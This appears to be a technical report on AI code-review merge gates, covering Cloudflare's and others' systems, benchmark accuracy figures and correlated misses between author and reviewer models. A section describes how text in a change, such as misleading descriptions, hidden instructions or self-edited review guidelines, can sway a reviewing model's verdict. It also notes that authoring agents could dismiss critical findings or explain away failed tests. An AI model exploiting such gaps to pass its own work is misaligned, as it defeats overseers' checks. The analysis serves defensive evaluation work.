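| Findings that remain | Action on GitLab |
|---|---|
| None, or only suggestions | Approve |
| Some warnings, but no risk to production | Approve with comments |
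| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Withdraw any earlier approval by the system |
| Any critical finding, or a risk to production | Request changes and block the merge |

Cloudflare deliberately favours approval, so a single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change. If a human reviewer comments "break glass", the system approves the change regardless of its findings. This lets staff ship an urgent fix or continue working when the model provider has an outage.

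Company standards can reduce the reviewer's discretion in some of these judgments. In *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*, Reimann explains that each standard marks its requirements as SHOULD or MUST. A new standard produces only recommendations at first. After Cloudflare promotes it to "enforced", the reviewer can withhold approval from a change that breaches a MUST requirement. By August 2026, the reviewer had flagged almost 230,000 breaches and withheld approval over about 16,000 of them (7%). Cloudflare has begun moving rules that don't need a language model to conventional programs, which return results in milliseconds.

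Cloudflare's four outcomes don't include a separate one for sending a person the cases the model can't settle, but other systems have such a route. RADAR sends a change to a person when its model reports low confidence. At PostHog, a software analytics company, an approval agent rejects any change containing words such as "security" or "privacy" and refers it to a human. A word list is crude, but it doesn't depend on the model's ability to identify cases it can't settle.

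### Cloudflare's volume, cost and overrides

Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 changes. Each change received 2.7 reviews on average because the system runs again when the author adds commits. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. A review cost $1.19 on average, from $0.20 for the smallest changes to $1.68 for those that got the full set of agents. Reviewing a change therefore cost about $3.25 on average, and the month's reviews cost about $156,000 in total.

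Staff used "break glass" to override the system 288 times, or for 0.6% of changes, the figure Cloudflare is proudest of. It is weak evidence of accuracy because staff have no need to override an approval, even a wrong one. A better measure would be the share of blocked changes that staff overrode, but Cloudflare doesn't say how many changes the system blocked. If it blocked 5% of changes, for example, staff overrode about 12% of the blocks.

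Developers can also resolve a finding by replying "won't fix" or "acknowledged". If they disagree with it, the coordinator reads their reasons and either accepts them or argues back. Cloudflare doesn't say whether these rules apply to critical findings or to replies written by agents. A gate for agents' changes should at least prevent the agent that wrote the change from dismissing a critical finding itself.

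Cloudflare reports 159,103 findings in total, but its figures for individual reviewers add up to 145,207. It says the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in the breakdown 8.6% of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical, and these made up 87% of all critical findings. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings were correct.

### Reading a change and running it

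Most of this process is reading, but a reviewer can also build the software and use it. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes how OpenHands, a company that develops coding agents, does both. One agent reads the diff and assesses its risk. Another works out what the change should affect, installs the software, tries the new behaviour through a browser or command line, and reports the commands, outputs and screenshots. If several different approaches fail, it reports what it couldn't verify. A merge gate should send such a change to a person rather than treat the incomplete test as a pass.

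| Defect | What reading can reveal | What running can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check | The gap, if the reviewer knows who should have access | The gap, if a test attempts the forbidden action |
| Incompatibility with a new Python version | The cause, if the reviewer knows what changed | A crash, if the tests use that version |
| Fault that depends on timing | A missing lock, but not every possible deadlock | A failure, if the bad timing happens to occur |
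| Break in another service | A changed interface, but not always its effects | A failure, if the test setup includes that service |
| Confusing or duplicated code | The problem itself | Usually nothing |

Running the code can also settle questions that more reading would not. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 agents, including some assigned to challenge findings, unanimously endorsed a false claim of a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. A single practical test disproved it.

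Test results still need interpretation. PyTorch's *mergedog* describes a tool that uses Claude to steer already approved changes through their automated tests. When seven checks failed on one change, Claude attributed the failures to network problems, a test that timed out and a test known to be unreliable, and the maintainer agreed and merged the change. On another change, a test crashed under Python 3.14 and Claude fixed the code. If a reviewing model is allowed to dismiss failed tests without a person's agreement, the tests no longer provide an independent check on its verdict.

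### Limiting the influence of the author's text

A change usually arrives with a title, a description and code comments, and the agent that made the change has often written all of them. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) warns that agents could produce misleading descriptions at scale because they write without human oversight. More reassuringly, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that, on one measure of similarity in meaning, agents' descriptions matched their edits with an average score of 0.94, compared with 0.93 for humans. But similarity is a poor test of truth, since "adds a permission check" and "removes a permission check" describe closely related edits with opposite effects.

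*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) found that text accompanying the code could change models' security verdicts even when the code stayed the same.

Telling the model to be sceptical isn't a dependable defence. The instruction that worked best in Liu and Gao's first tests didn't help on new code. They had more success when a separate model call checked each claim against the code and the reviewing model was told which claims had failed. With false assurances present, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 percentage points on 300 new pairs of functions. The gain for a second model was half as large and not statistically significant. The claims in this study were notes about specific operations, which are easier to check than a description such as "minor cleanup".

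A team can also withhold the author's text from the reviewer. A reviewer looking for security holes can often work without it, but one checking whether the change does its job needs a description of that job. The original request from a trusted person is better evidence of what the job was than the author's summary.

The change may also contain instructions addressed to the reviewer, and a language model has no reliable way to separate these from the material it should judge. Cloudflare uses tags to mark the sections of its prompt, and removes those tags from user-written text so that a change's description can't pass for another section. This doesn't protect against a persuasive sentence in ordinary language.

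Review guidelines also need protection. GitHub (2026) announced in July that Copilot now reads a team's custom instructions from the branch under review instead of the branch it will merge into. OpenHands does the same. This makes new guidelines easy to test, but it also lets a change alter the standards for its own review. A person should approve any edit to the guidelines, as with Claude Ship's policy file. The same GitHub update put Copilot's reviews behind a firewall by default, which limits what a misled reviewer can reach over the network.

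Mergedog is stricter about what it trusts. When a maintainer approves a change, the tool trusts the exact state of the files and the visible text on the page. Before passing anything to Claude, it removes the earlier edit history and text a human could easily overlook, such as the contents of collapsed sections. If new content arrives from an untrusted source, the tool stops. Claude can work in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. A person must still give the final merge command.

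This protection depends on how well the maintainer reads the change. Mergedog also treats its own commits as trusted, so Claude's later repairs can go through the tests before a person has read them. The maintainer gets a summary of Claude's work before deciding whether to merge.

In a gate without human approval, no person marks the content as safe. The gate can still remove hidden text, and it can cancel an approval whenever someone edits the description or adds commits.

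## How many defects reviewing models catch

Published accuracy figures for reviewing models range from about 8% to more than 99%. The models differ, but much of the spread arises because researchers and vendors use "accuracy" for at least four different measurements.

### Four measures that all get called accuracy

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on known defects | The share of defects on a prepared list that the model reports | Defects that nobody put on the list |
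| Precision of comments | The share of the model's comments that are correct | Defects that the model missed |
| Acted-on share | The share of comments after which the author edits the code | Missed defects, and whether the edit was necessary |
| False-approval rate | The share of approved changes that contain a serious defect | Sound changes that the model held up |

The false-approval rate is the share of approved changes that are defective. It is the only one of the four measures that describes a gate, since recall, precision and the acted-on share describe comments. It is easy to confuse with the share of defective changes that the model approves, which counts the same mistakes but divides them by the number of defective changes.

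In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) ran Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, on 174 changes that each had a known defect. The tool found only 8.1% of the defects, although language models acting as judges rated 78.0% of its comments useful.

### From recall to false approvals

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain a serious defect. Suppose also that the reviewing model catches 80 of the defective changes and wrongly flags 20% of the 900 sound ones, or 180. It then blocks 260 changes and approves 740. The approved changes include the 20 defective ones it missed, so its false-approval rate is 2.7%. Only 80 of the 260 blocked changes, or 31%, have a serious defect.

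Developers using this model would mostly see its blocks, and might well call it unreliable because more than two thirds of those blocks are mistaken. They wouldn't see the 20 false approvals until something broke.

If d is the share of changes that are defective, r the model's recall and f the share of sound changes it blocks, the false-approval rate is

d(1 − r) / [d(1 − r) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

The result depends heavily on d. Here is the same model, with the same recall and the same tendency to flag sound code, at three defect rates:

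| Defective changes per 1,000 | Approved | Defective among the approved | Blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 794 | 2 (0.25%) | 206 | 4% |
| 100 | 740 | 20 (2.7%) | 260 | 31% |
| 300 | 620 | 60 (9.7%) | 380 | 63% |

As the share of defective changes rises, more of the model's blocks are correct, but more of its approvals are wrong. A precision figure from one company's codebase is therefore weak evidence of how the tool will perform on another's. Risk routing can also make a reviewer's approvals look very safe simply by sending it fewer defective changes, whether or not the reviewer is good at catching them.

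When a reviewing model has low recall, the changes it approves are almost as likely to be defective as unreviewed ones. If the model in the original example caught a third of the defects instead of 80%, 8.5% of the changes it approved would be defective, compared with 10% if the team merged everything without review. With Gemini Code Assist's recall of 8.1% and no mistaken blocks, the figure would be 9.3%.

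The formula needs the share of defective changes that the reviewer blocks, but benchmarks nearly always measure the share of defects that its comments identify. Either share can be higher. Cloudflare's system approves a change despite a single warning, so a model could report a defect as a warning, get full credit in a benchmark and still approve the change. A model could also miss the defect but block the change for another reason.

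### What the answer key leaves out

To measure recall, researchers need a list of the defects in each change, and how they make it affects the score. One option is to plant the defects, as OpenAI did for CriticGPT, a model that criticised code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and then ranked critiques of the altered code. They also judged whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks, because a critique that finds a serious bug may also make a false claim. CriticGPT worked from a question and an answer. Trębacz and colleagues, who built OpenAI's later reviewer, say this earlier research shaped their methods but wasn't suitable for practical deployment.

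When researchers plant a bug in each sample, they know it is there and where it is. A planted bug usually sits in one place in code that otherwise works, while a real one may come from a misunderstanding that affects several files, which tends to make planted bugs easier to find. But contractors who are trying to be subtle may write bugs that are harder to find than accidental ones, so it isn't obvious whether planted bugs lead to overestimating or underestimating how many real defects reviewers catch.

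Planted bugs are more worrying when a language model writes them. Qodo, a company that sells AI code review, built a benchmark of 100 changes and 580 issues this way. DeepSource's *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* objects that there is no evidence these bugs resemble real defects. DeepSource has its own product to sell, but the objection is a good one, because a reviewing model may be especially good at spotting the kinds of mistake that a similar model tends to generate when asked for a bug.

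Researchers can also create a test change by undoing the later fix of a real bug. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing security benchmarks for mostly doing this. If a fix added a missing length check, for example, undoing it produces a tiny change that conspicuously deletes the check. The original change might have added 500 lines without the check, and a reviewer would have had to notice that it was missing.

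Many benchmarks score a reviewing model against the comments that human reviewers left on a change. As *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* points out, these comments can be nitpicks that the change's author accepted for social reasons, and they omit any defects the reviewers missed. Suppose a change has two real defects and the human reviewer noticed one. A model that reports the other defect and one false alarm scores zero for both recall and precision, although its true recall and precision are both 50%.

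### Scores against human reviewers' comments

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 changes from 12 popular Python projects. Human reviewers had requested substantive revisions to 500 of them, and the other 500 were clean as far as the researchers could establish. The best combination of tool and model, PR-Review with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, found 23.18% of the requested revisions (recall), and 16.65% of its comments matched a requested revision (precision). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 19.38%.

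These figures probably understate the share of defects a merge gate would catch. Only 31.8% of the requested revisions concerned what the software does, and the rest were mostly about how the code is organised or written. On the functional revisions, the same combination had a recall of 40.72%, and PR-Review reached 50.62% with another model, DeepSeek-R1. The models tested also date from 2025.

Because it includes 500 clean changes, SWR-Bench is unusually close to a test of a merge gate. Zeng and colleagues could have asked each tool for a verdict and counted how many flawed changes it approved and how many clean ones it blocked, but their main results count comments. The best combination averaged 1.10 false alarms per change. That could mean one on nearly every change or several on a few, and only the second pattern would be tolerable in a gate.

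Whether a model's comment matches a person's is a matter of judgment, and automated measures of text similarity are a very poor guide. When Zeng and colleagues asked experts to choose the better of two reviews, one common measure, BLEU, matched their choice less often than chance. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses a more practical method. A separate coding agent revises the change according to the review, and tests then check whether the revision resolves the issue that the human reviewer raised. The systems tested, which included Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Devin Review, identified only about 40% of the issues. A vague comment gets no credit, but a good comment can also fail if the coding agent repairs the code badly.

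### Scores against bugs that people fixed later

Bugs found after the merge are more relevant to a gate, because they got through. Pereira and colleagues started with SWE-bench, a collection of real Python bugs and their fixes, and traced each bug back to the change that introduced it. The best reviewers in their test found about 33% of these bugs. They conclude that review agents should assist people rather than gate merges.

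This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it, because every defect in the test had already got past whatever review the project gave it. The original human reviewers would therefore score zero. The 33% is the share of the defects people missed that a model caught, so it can't show whether the model is better or worse than a person overall. The strongest model that Pereira and colleagues tested was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since superseded. It worked from the diff, either in a single call or with further rounds of self-criticism. With self-criticism, it found 45.8% of high-severity defects.

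*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* reports much higher recall for newer models that could explore the repository and run code. Its benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 buggy changes from 98 open-source repositories. A human reviewer caught the bug before the merge in half of them, and someone found it afterwards in the other half. The model isn't told that there is a bug. It ranks its findings by severity, and only the top five count. Claude Opus 5, the best performer, found 79.6% of the bugs caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards, or 71.9% overall. The best score five months earlier was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

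These two results allow a rough comparison with people. If human reviewers catch a share h of all the bugs that eventually come to light, Opus 5 would catch 0.796h + 0.642(1 − h) of them. That is more than the human reviewers catch whenever h is below about 76%. The estimate assumes that the benchmark's bugs are typical of the bugs that reviewers catch and of the ones they miss, and it leaves out bugs that nobody has found.

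Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from one large company's private code. The researchers attribute part of the drop to bugs that require more knowledge of the project. Models may also have done better on the public repositories because they saw them, including the later fixes, during training. A company considering a merge gate usually has private code, so its results will probably be closer to the lower scores.

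Tracing a bug to the change that introduced it is also error-prone, because a later cleanup that only moved a line can look like the line's origin. CRBugBench used a language model to check for this, which cut its candidate pairs of bugs and changes from 1,168 to 736. Pereira and colleagues had no equivalent step, so some of their 174 changes may not contain the defect that the reviewer was supposed to find, which would lower every score in their test.

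Recall also depends on how much a team spends, so a recall figure is hard to use without the settings and the price. In the CRBugBench tests, more reasoning effort raised one model's recall from 36% to 57% at 23 times the cost. Prompts that encouraged the model to explore the code more widely were far better value, raising recall by up to 5.8% at about 10% more cost.

### Security flaws and wrong explanations

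Models vary widely in how many security flaws they catch. Yang and colleagues collected 265 real changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into nine critical systems, including Firefox and OpenSSL. Recall across eight frontier models ranged from 32.5% to 78.1%, with Grok 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol scoring highest.

In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that held the flaw but described a different mechanism. A person reading that comment might look at the right file and notice the real flaw. An authoring agent is more likely to fix the problem as described and resubmit the change with the flaw still in it. If a model approves a flawed change on one reading in five, and its readings are independent, the change has a 49% chance of being approved at least once in three submissions (1 − 0.8³). A model's readings aren't actually independent, so the true chance is probably lower,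 but a gate that allows unlimited attempts has a higher false-approval rate than a one-time test suggests.

Specialised security tools didn't reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly because it abstained, while Anthropic's Defending Code raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost. A gate that treats a review without findings as an approval will wrongly approve a flawed change whenever the reviewer abstains on it.

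### The Martian benchmark and vendors' own tests

Companies that sell reviewing models often publish comparisons that their own products win. According to DeepSource, Greptile scored 82% in its own test and 45% in a test that a rival, Augment Code, ran on the same five repositories. Different methods, rather than bias, explain some of this gap. Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks* notes that Augment had added more issues to the answer key after a manual review, and that it measured precision as well as recall. Greptile's test measured only whether each product caught one known bug per change. It also covered only 50 changes, so a score of 82% is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%.

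The AI research company Martian released Code Review Bench, an independent benchmark, in March 2026. Its offline test uses 50 changes and 173 human-verified "golden" comments. A language model matches each tool's review to these comments and calculates precision and recall, as shmulc explains in *Stop "Vibe Merging"*. Because an agent can memorise a fixed test, the second part of the benchmark tracks what happens to review comments on public changes. The first release covered 17 tools and more than 200,000 changes, according to *AI Code Review* by CodeAnt AI, a vendor that ranked third with an F1 score of 51.7%.

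By 30 July, Greptile led the online part of Martian's code review benchmark, with a precision of 76.2%, a recall of 50.6% and an F1 score of 60.8%. *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Butler, 2026), published by Greptile itself, reports these figures. The online part counts a comment as good if a developer acts on it, so precision here is the share of comments that developers acted on. Recall is harder to interpret, because nobody has a complete list of the defects in 200,000 public changes, and any substitute list contains only issues that somebody noticed. The tools also review different repositories, so a tool with more careful customers could score higher without finding more bugs.

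### OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures

OpenAI's main published figure is also the share of review comments that lead to an edit. Trębacz and colleagues report that when the company's reviewer comments on a change, the author responds with an edit in 52.7% of cases. The reviewer comments on 36% of changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead to an edit, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people.

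The share of comments that are acted on is a reasonable measure of whether people find a tool's comments worth reading. It is less informative when an agent responds to the comments, as often happens at OpenAI, where Codex helps with many of the edits. An agent that follows every suggestion would push the share to 100%, whether or not the suggestions were right. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

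They also compared the reviewer's recall on code written by Codex and code written by people, using known issues from OpenAI's own codebase. This is the closest any of these sources comes to a controlled test on agent-written changes. At every level of effort, GPT-5.1-Codex found a larger share of the issues in the human-written code, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as effort was reduced. The gap might arise because Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, or because the bugs in Codex's code are harder to find. Either way, a recall figure from human-written code is likely to be too high for a gate that mostly handles agents' changes.

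This test is easier than real reviewing because its answer key contains only issues that an earlier review model found and people then confirmed. Defects that OpenAI's review models consistently miss would therefore be absent from the test, and those defects matter most to a gate without human reviewers.

Anthropic's best-known figure for its Code Review tool is that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This would imply a precision above 99% only if engineers marked every wrong finding. If they marked only one wrong finding in 20, nearly 20% of the findings could be wrong. The figure also doesn't measure how many defects the tool missed, because engineers can mark only the findings it reports.

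Anthropic also reports that the share of its changes with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the tool. This increase doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers catch more serious defects. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a controlled study in which model-written reviews led expert developers to find more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones.

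Code Review reports at least one finding on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. If it were the merge gate, blocking every change with a finding would stop most large changes. A team would therefore have to block only on severe findings, and the share of defects caught would depend on whether the model ranked their severity correctly.

### Why a merge rate is not an accuracy rate

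*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, April 2026) seems to give a much bleaker view of reviews by models alone. The study examined 3,109 changes from a public dataset of agents' work on GitHub. Projects merged 45.20% of the changes that only review bots had commented on, compared with 68.37% of those that only people had commented on. The paper concludes that review bots can't effectively replace human reviewers.

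The comparison is smaller than the headline suggests, with 281 changes in the bot group and 1,176 in the human group. None of the bots approved or rejected anything, so someone or something else decided each merge, and the comparison is not one of merge gates. Some of the bots may not have been language models. The one with the most abandoned changes belongs to GitHub Advanced Security, a product best known for conventional code scanning.

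Chowdhury and colleagues identified reviewers by their comments, so they would have missed anyone who read a change closely and approved it without commenting. Such a change could end up in the bot-only group. Approval without comment may not be rare, since 46% of merged changes in Graphite's data had no comments.

Even with perfect records, a merge rate wouldn't measure accuracy. A reviewer that approved everything could have a merge rate of 100%, while a perfect reviewer in the earlier example would stop the 100 defective changes and have a merge rate of 90%. Projects also reject changes that work, because they don't want the feature or someone else has already fixed the bug. A human comment is often a sign that a maintainer is interested in the change, which makes a merge more likely before the review has any effect. About 20% of the bot-only changes were still open, compared with 10%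 of the human-only ones, which fits this explanation. Excluding open changes, the merge rates are 56% for bot-only changes and 76% for human-only ones.

The paper also attributes the abandoned changes to noisy comments. It used keywords that indicate a serious problem to identify important comments. In 60.2% of the 98 abandoned bot-only changes, no more than 30% of the comments were important by this measure. But the researchers didn't calculate the same figure for the 127 bot-only changes that merged, so readers can't tell whether the comments on abandoned changes were noisier. The keyword method could also miss a correct comment that used different words.

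Still, other evidence suggests that people ignore the comments of many review bots. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an analysis in which developers addressed 60% of human comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from review agents. OpenAI's 52.7% is much closer to the human figure, but OpenAI was reporting on its own tool.

Maintainers' decisions are inconsistent as well. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to judge changes that models had written for 95 tasks and that had passed automated tests. The maintainers also judged reference solutions written by people, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change. They didn't always approve the reference solutions, so a rejected change may be sound. METR adjusted its results to account for this.

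### Testing the verdict itself

Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's announcement gives a false-approval rate, and the benchmarks' headline results don't include one. Revert and incident rates after automated merges come closer to measuring this, but they include only defects that somebody noticed.

A team could measure its own rate by replaying old changes through the complete gate and recording the verdicts. The CRBugBench paper recommends building a test from the bugs in a team's own repositories, which would supply the defective changes. The team would also need sound changes of similar size, like those in SWR-Bench, to measure how often the gate blocks good code. It could then put both results into the formula above, with its estimate of how many incoming changes are defective.

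Estimating a miss rate of around 20% to within five percentage points takes about 250 defective changes. If one change in 100 has a serious defect, a team would have to examine about 25,000 new changes to find that many, so old bugs are much easier to collect. They should come from agent-written changes where possible, because OpenAI found that its reviewer did worse on code written by Codex. The test should also let the authoring agent respond to each rejection and resubmit, up to the number of attempts the real gate allows, and count a defective change as a false approval if any attempt is approved with the defect still in it.

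## When author and reviewer miss the same defects

An authoring agent usually checks its own work before submitting a change, so the defects that reach the reviewing model are ones another language model has already missed. If the two models tend to miss the same kinds of defects, the reviewer will catch a smaller share of the remaining defects than its benchmark recall suggests, even without any collusion between the models.

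### Why a second reviewer adds less than its score suggests

Suppose that an author and a reviewer each miss 20% of defects. It is tempting to multiply the two figures and conclude that both miss only 4%. That is right only if the misses are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to miss a defect because the author missed it. The general rule has an extra term:

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + covariance

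Let A be 1 for each defect the author misses and 0 for each one it finds, and define B the same way for the reviewer. A × B is 1 only when both miss, so its average over all defects is the share that both miss. The covariance of A and B is defined as that average minus the average of A times the average of B. The share that both miss is therefore the product of their individual miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive when the two models tend to miss the same defects.

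Differences in difficulty are enough to make it positive. Suppose that 80% of defects are easy and each model misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each model misses 80% of those. Within each group, the models' misses are independent. Starting with 1,000 defects:

| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All defects | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Left after the author's own check | 40 | 160 | 200 |
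| Left after the reviewing model | 2 | 128 | 130 |
| Left after a third model of the same kind | 0 | 102 | 102 |

The author and reviewer each miss 20% of the defects, and both miss the same 13%. If their misses were independent, the overlap would be 4%. The difference, 0.09, is the covariance between their misses. Out of 1,000 defects, 200 remain after the author removes the ones it catches, and the reviewer misses 130 of those, or 65%. The reviewer's recall falls from 80% on the full list to 35% on the remaining defects because four fifths of them are hard.

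If both models miss the same share m of defects, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the reviewer misses this share of what the author left:

m + ρ(1 − m)

In the example, the correlation ρ is about 0.56. The reviewer would miss 40% of the defects the author left in if the correlation were 0.25, and all of them if it were 1.

Recall measured on planted bugs may be too high for the gate, because the test may include easy defects that an authoring agent would have removed itself. Recall measured on the defects that the same agent left in its finished changes should not be discounted for this, because that test already excludes the easy ones.

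### The theory's origin in duplicate programs

Engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write their own versions of the same program. The computer would run every version at once and use the answer most of them gave. The Airbus A310's slat and flap controls used two programs and disconnected if the programs' outputs kept disagreeing. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

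Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams don't guarantee this. For each possible input, they considered the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on it. Call this proportion θ. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

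average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance here takes the place of the covariance above. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if almost every input is equally difficult. So two programs can fail together more often than chance even if their authors worked independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also asked whether adding more versions always helps when the majority decides. The example above shows why it might not. If a gate blocks a change only when most of its reviewing models flag a defect, three models miss 18.5% of all defects and five miss 18.9%, hardly better than the 20% that one model misses. Most of the models miss each hard defect, so they outvote any model that finds it. With three models, a gate that blocks a change on any single flag misses only about 10%, but it also blocks on every model's false alarms.

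Their variance formula describes programmers drawn from one population. If two checks have different weaknesses, the covariance between their miss rates can be negative, and the pair then misses fewer defects than independence would predict. Suppose the author has the same miss rates as before, but the reviewer misses 23.75% of easy defects and only 5% of hard ones. The reviewer still misses 20% overall, yet the pair misses only 1.75%. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extended this theory from duplicate programs to combinations of fault-finding methods, which are much closer to code review.

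### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on the subject. Twenty-seven students at two universities worked separately from the same specification, each writing a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. They then ran every program on one million more random tests and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

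Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst passed 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities also failed on the same tests, so the overlap didn't come from students at one university learning the same bad habits. In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

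Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in mathematical knowledge. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer's precision is limited.

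About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of the problem may be harder than others. They also suggest that compilers and tests may remove the more idiosyncratic faults and leave the shared ones, as in the worked example. A coding agent that runs its tests before submitting a change may filter its defects in the same way.

Proponents of duplicate programs criticised the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The experiment covered only one problem, most of the students had little professional experience, and the longest program had 1,004 lines. It doesn't show that a second version is useless. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that diverse versions can improve reliability over a single version, but no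 agreement on how much. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent correlated failures.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models learn from overlapping material, which is a reason to expect their errors to overlap even when different companies build them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong answer at random. On the other, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

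Two models were more likely to agree on wrong answers if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Choosing a reviewer from another company could therefore help less as models improve.

However, a team can't use these percentages as values of ρ in the formula, because they measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Two models could both be wrong no more often than chance would predict and still choose the same wrong answer every time. Answering multiple-choice questions is also very different from reading a change to a codebase.

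Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that corrects for chance agreement. This matters because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right, or both be wrong, on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. The simplest version of the correction is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

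so if the models actually coincided on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.5. The researchers' full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each answer. They too found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

### Shared ignorance and favouritism

A reviewing model may approve a bad change because it has the same gap in its knowledge as the author. It may also judge code more leniently when that code resembles its own. Both produce false approvals, but they need different remedies. Hiding the author's identity might reduce favouritism, but it won't supply knowledge the reviewer lacks, such as the fact that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line.

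Studies of models as judges often find apparent favouritism. Goel and colleagues cite two papers from 2024 in which models favoured their own output, and their experiment extends the result to similar models. They had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy.

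Goel and colleagues call this "affinity bias", but shared ignorance could produce it without any preference for similar models. A judge without an answer key has to rely on its own knowledge, so it will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. The researchers measured similarity partly by the overlap in models' wrong answers, so the judge is most likely to accept errors from the models most similar to it. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company. They explain this as the model counting shared errors as correct.

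An experiment could separate the two causes by rewriting a defective change so that its names and formatting no longer resemble the reviewer's own style but the program behaves the same. If the reviewer catches the defect only in the rewritten version, the style was affecting its judgment. If it misses the defect in both versions, it more likely lacks the knowledge to recognize it.

OpenAI's finding that its reviewer did worse on Codex's code than on people's code doesn't separate these causes.

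### Swapping authors and reviewers on programming tasks

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, came closer to testing a merge gate by trying every combination of two models as author and reviewer. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which they ran through Codex, on 116 medium and hard contest-style programming problems. The reviewer read the problem and the author's program but couldn't run any code, then returned either the original or a corrected version. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether the result worked.

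| Author | Programs that failed before review | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working programs broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | Claude | 26 | 5 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 84.5% |
| Claude | 10 | Claude | 3 | 3 | 91.4% |
| Claude | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 82.8% |

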